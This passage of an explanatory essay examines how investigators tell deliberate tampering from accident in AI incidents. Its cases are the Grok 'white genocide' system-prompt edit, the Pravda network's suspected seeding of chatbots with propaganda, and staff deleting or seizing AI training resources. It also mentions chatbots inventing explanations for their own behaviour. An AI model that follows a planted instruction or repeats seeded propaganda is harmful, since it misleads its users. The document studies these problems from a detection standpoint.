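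Tian gave his account to Bloomberg in October 2026. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, he admitted shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and said that this had been wrong. A court found that he had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and stripped him of his wages. His admission establishes a deliberate act that bypassed the company's procedures, but not the secret code changes that ByteDance alleges.

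In another Chinese case, the evidence of intent came from private messages. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that in September 2024 an engineer named Wang, at a company in Beijing, used an old login to delete another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed only after 17 hours, when 89 terabytes of training material and models were gone and the department's AI training had stopped.

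Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted them to make room for an outside acquaintance's models. The deletion command was consistent with both explanations, but prosecutors had also found messages in which Wang agreed to let the acquaintance use the company's computing power. More than a month after the deletion, he wrote that he would dare to do it again. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

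### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In one example from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. Users could see that something was wrong without a control chart, because the replies were public and had so little to do with their questions.

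Grok's "white genocide" replies lasted only a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), but xAI didn't explain them until late the next day. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 on the morning of the incident. The edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. xAI could date the edit to within minutes, which suggests it kept a useful record of prompt changes.

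Grok's outputs alone were fairly good evidence of a deliberate instruction. A faulty server can fill an answer with stray characters, but it is very unlikely to make a chatbot raise the same political subject whether people ask about baseball or television. Space Daily reports that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots often invent reasons for their behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds, though it was consistent with xAI's account.

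It was much harder to establish that the edit was unauthorised, and the public has only xAI's word for it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. The repetition could mean that xAI had weak controls, or that the explanation was a convenient excuse.

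Two months later, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, 2025) reports that xAI removed an instruction in response. An approved instruction with bad effects can look like an unauthorised one to people reading a chatbot's answers. To distinguish them, an investigator needs to know who added the instruction and whether they had permission.

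After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised that staff could no longer change them without a review. Outsiders can now check whether a change in Grok's behaviour matches a change in the published prompts, provided xAI publishes the version it actually uses.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, and chatbots sometimes repeat its false claims. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that somebody has planted propaganda in AI systems or only that the chatbots lacked better sources.

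ExecutiveGov cites two pieces of work as evidence of deliberate seeding. A study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cite websites connected to the network.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made the best-known measurement by testing ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Supporters of the seeding theory add that the sites publish millions of articles but attract few human readers, so the articles may be meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI models. But the sites might publish that much for other reasons, such as to improve their position in search results or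 to impress whoever funds them.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues argued for the other explanation later in 2025, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mostly when established news outlets had written little about the subject, a gap researchers call a data void. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented it.

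The two error rates are not directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed a claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. These prompts are a good test of how a chatbot responds to a determined user, but they will produce more errors than ordinary questions.

The two explanations are also compatible, because one concerns why the network publishes its articles and the other concerns why chatbots repeat them. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers. How often chatbots repeat the articles is therefore poor evidence of intent, since a chatbot with no better source would cite the same pages whether their author was writing for chatbots or for people. Evidence of intent would have to come from the people who run the network, for example their plans, payments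 or messages.

Two experiments could help explain why chatbots repeat claims from Pravda sites. The first is to ask a model the same questions with web search on and off. If it repeats a claim only when it can search, the claim probably comes from the search results. If it also repeats the claim with search off, it probably learned it in training. The second is to publish accurate articles on a neglected subject and ask the questions again. If the chatbots cited Pravda sites because of a data void, they should mostly stop once their search tools can find the new articles.
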